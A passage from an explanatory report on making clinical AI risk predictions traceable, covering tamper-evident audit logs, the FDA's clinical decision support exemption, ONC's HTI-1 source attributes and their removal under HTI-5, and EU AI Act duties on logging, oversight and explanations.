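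Privacy is a reason to store less, since a full log duplicates some of the most sensitive parts of the record. Xu recommends storing patient data in prompts as hashes or substitute codes where feasible, with the full content recoverable only under stricter access. But a reviewer can use a hash only to confirm that a rebuilt prompt matches the original, and the hospital can rebuild the prompt only if the record still contains the 1.4. The log also exposes staff to blame, because a six-second review may look like negligence to someone who doesn't know that the doctor had just examined the patient. Xu would let hospitals use the log for quality review under existing peer-review protections and let courts apply their normal rules on evidence.

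Someone with a reason to hide a mistake might also alter the log. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering among the main threats to clinical AI systems and suggests hash chaining, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Changing an entry then breaks its link to the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body. Public blockchains offer similar protection, but *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) warns that they may be too slow for clinical use and recommends a ledger with restricted membership instead. Neither paper reports a working system.

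Chaining cannot show that an entry was right when it was recorded. It does suit late corrections, because the laboratory's corrected value of 2.4 has to be added after the 1.4 instead of replacing it.

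## What do regulators require to be traceable?

None of the main American and European rules on clinical software expressly requires software to link each reason it gives for a predicted risk to the supporting entries in the patient's record. However, one American exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and an American certification rule made software companies describe their models. The European Union's AI Act requires logs, information for users and human oversight, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

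### The American exemption for software that a clinician can review

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some of this software out of the legal definition of a device. The exemption is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first of its four criteria, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) the other three. Software has to meet all of them:

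1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

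The fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose, so a developer could meet it even if clinicians rarely opened the evidence, which seems to be common.

The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It does not bind developers or courts, but it shows how the agency is likely to act. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The head of the FDA said the revision would promote innovation in artificial intelligence, although the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

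According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by stating, in the software itself or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language explanation of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the individual patient and other "knowns" and "unknowns" the professional should consider.

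The criterion therefore comes closest to the check of support, because a professional who reviews the basis of a recommendation judges whether the facts justify it. "Basis" also suggests the check of use, since a recommendation does not rest on a fact that played no part in the calculation. If the unknowns include missing measurements, the guidance also covers a small part of completeness. The criterion does not require a stored rule that reproduces the evidence.

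### Risk scores and urgent decisions

It is harder to say whether a predicted risk meets the third criterion. A risk of 30% is not itself a recommendation, though it may support one. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease or condition counted as a specific diagnostic output and failed the criterion, so a sepsis predictor would usually have been a device. Cooley calls the 2026 changes incremental, and some risk scores may still be devices. It is even less clear whether a predicted risk of death meets the criterion, because death is not a disease.

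Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of that language in 2026 but left the old position in at least one passage, possibly by oversight. Under the fourth criterion, the agency will now consider how quickly the professional has to decide, and how automated the software is, when it judges whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

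This is a more sensible place for the question. A doctor with two minutes to decide cannot review the basis from a list of thirty statements, even if it is complete and accurate, but might be able to from a list of three.

### A label for the model

A second American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for health-record software. It is voluntary for software companies, but according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

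ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the programme's requirements for decision support. The rule covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition applies regardless of risk or intended use, so it could include a tool that the FDA does not regulate. A company that supplied such a tool as part of a certified product had to provide "source attributes" for the tool. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* also applies this requirement to tools that another party developed.

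There were 31 source attributes for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- when the developer released and revised it
- its output, its intended use and the uses it is not suitable for
- the training and test data
- whether it uses particular demographic or social information about patients

Users had to be able to read these in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

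A source attribute describes where the model came from, whereas a source observation is an entry in one patient's record. A company could publish all 31 attributes for a sepsis tool that cites a lactate value nobody measured. The rule therefore requires none of the five checks for an individual prediction. It does cover matters that those checks miss, such as whether the developer trained the model on patients like those in the hospital using it.

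### The removal of the label

On 29 December 2025, the health department (HHS) proposed removing these requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. It drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

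The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, but it deletes the source-attribute requirements from the decision-support criterion, § 170.315(b)(11). According to the National Law Review, the deleted parts are paragraph (iv), on supporting source attributes; paragraph (v), on access and changes to them; and paragraph (vi), on managing the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements apply until the deletions take effect on 28 December 2026.

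ONC mainly argues that the label did not help in patient care. Developers told the agency that most clinical users did not engage with it. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

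The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). This figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the label cost.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most comments on the label opposed its removal, and that some argued its real readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that hospitals and clinicians objected to having to vet AI tools themselves without standard disclosures.

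ONC responded to the general complaint about shifting costs by saying that customers probably already pay for the removed functions. But in its analysis, the agency assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation instead of lowering prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals may therefore pay the same amount and also have to ask for the information.

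The opponents have the better argument. Few clinicians need to read about training data during a shift, so low use at the bedside is a poor measure of the label's value to a purchasing committee. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts and require them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power.

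The FDA's recommendations may also preserve some of the label's content. The agency recommends that developers seeking to exempt their software from device regulation disclose its intended use, patient population, inputs, development and validation. This information overlaps considerably with the source attributes, so these developers still have a reason to publish them, though no longer in ONC's standard form. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, including HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026.

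### When the European duties begin

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital that uses it. A clinical prediction system can be high-risk in two ways.

The usual way for a clinical AI system to be classed as high-risk is through medical device law. The system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs that assessment, so most commercial predictors for intensive care would be high-risk. Software that a hospital builds only for its own patients may not be, because device law can exempt it from outside assessment.

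The other way is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for emergency patient triage, but not clinical prediction in general.

The EU has postponed the duties for both groups. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law took effect on 27 July and set two new dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | Clinical example | Original date | New date |
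|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use (Annex III) | Software that ranks patients in an emergency department | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product (Annex I) | A sepsis predictor sold as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the medical-device regulations to another part of Annex I. Most of the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to devices directly, so manufacturers preparing for the August 2028 date need to track the proposal.

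### Logs, information, oversight and explanations

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to ensure "traceability of the functioning" of the system. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in practice. Tracing the software's operation in this way is different from tracing a statement to its source, such as a blood-pressure reading.

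The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. For a clinical predictor, the Act does not specify whether the log must include the patient's data, the evidence units or the text shown on the screen.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or other law requires it. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months might be about to delete the log of the 14:00 prediction when a reviewer asks about the death six months earlier.

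Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for a system that can explain very little.

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

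- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override it

A clinician can do this much better with true and relevant evidence, so the article gives developers a reason to meet the support and completeness checks, but it doesn't require them to show the evidence for each prediction.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision only when it is based on a system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue might have this right, but an intensive care patient whose doctors used a sepsis predictor normally would not, because the predictor is high-risk through device law rather than Annex III. Since the right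 depends on the system being high-risk, it probably has little practical force before December 2027.

The right also covers less than its name suggests. The hospital must explain the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements. This concerns how the prediction affected the hospital's decision, while the check of use concerns how the evidence affected the prediction. A hospital might say that a nurse considered the predicted risk along with the patient's symptoms, without mentioning which measurements produced that prediction.

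The next table compares the rules with the five checks:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Checks on the evidence for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption, fourth criterion | In force | Support; use, if "basis" means what the software relied on; a little of completeness |
| ONC source attributes | In force until 28 December | None |
| AI Act, logging | Not yet applicable | None by name, though good logs make location and recomputation possible |
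| AI Act, information for users | Not yet applicable | Support in part; use only where the system can explain its output |
| AI Act, human oversight | Not yet applicable | Support and completeness, indirectly |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Little practical force yet | None directly |

### Testing an evidence list against the FDA's criteria

Suppose a company sells a sepsis predictor to hospitals in the United States and the EU. For the invented patient, it shows a risk of 30% and three statements: minimum MAP is at most 65, last heart rate is higher than 110, and maximum lactate is higher than 2.0. Each statement has its source window, 16:00 to 24:00, and a link to the readings. These statements are the predictor's only input.

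This design does better than most on the fourth criterion. The clinician can open the window, see that the lowest pressure was 64, and judge whether one low reading matters. A paragraph that a language model wrote after the prediction would be weaker, because it could include findings the predictor never received. But the statute doesn't define "basis" or specify whether an explanation of that kind is enough.

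It also doesn't specify how much of the calculation the clinician must be able to follow. The list shows what went into the predictor but not how three statements became 30%. The FDA recommends a plain-language account, which suggests that a general description of the algorithm may be enough. An additive model would leave less doubt, because it could also show each statement's share of the risk.

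The guidance calls for informing professionals of relevant unknowns, so the list should also include any measurements that nobody took. Otherwise the clinician could review a false basis, such as the statements TreeText-CTS can produce from empty windows.

The design could still fail the other criteria. Under the 2022 guidance, "pattern" in the first criterion included repeated measurements from a signal acquisition system. If the FDA still interprets it that way, a predictor that summarises eight hours of readings from an arterial line may fail however clearly it displays them. Heart rates that a nurse enters in the record every few hours are more like ordinary medical information, but the statute doesn't specify how many readings make a pattern. The design could also fail because the 30% is a risk score for a specific condition and because treating sepsis is urgent.

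A cautious company would therefore assume this product is a device and ask the FDA. The evidence list would still help clinicians, but it could not exempt the product on its own.

### Testing the same list against the AI Act

In the EU, the product would probably be high-risk under the AI Act as a medical device, with duties applying from August 2028. Storing the source window, the rule and the model version with every prediction would be a good start on logging, because an investigator could then find the right part of the record. But the Act doesn't specify whether the log must preserve the values themselves or can just point to a record that may change.

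To comply with Article 13, the instructions should explain that "at most 65" is a threshold, that the predictor doesn't receive the exact pressure, and how the software treats missing readings.

Human oversight is harder to assess. The list gives a clinician a specific reason to override the prediction if, for example, the reading of 64 came from a faulty sensor, but not if the software left out the sedative that lowered the pressure. Article 14 requires that people can interpret the output correctly. This arguably includes knowing about strong evidence against it, but the article doesn't mention contrary evidence or specify how many statements a person can realistically oversee on a busy ward.

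The patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 as long as the product only predicts sepsis on the ward. If the hospital used the same software to decide whom to treat first in the emergency department, and the company intended it for that purpose, the right could apply. The hospital could then use the three statements in its answer, but it would also have to explain what its staff did with the 30%.
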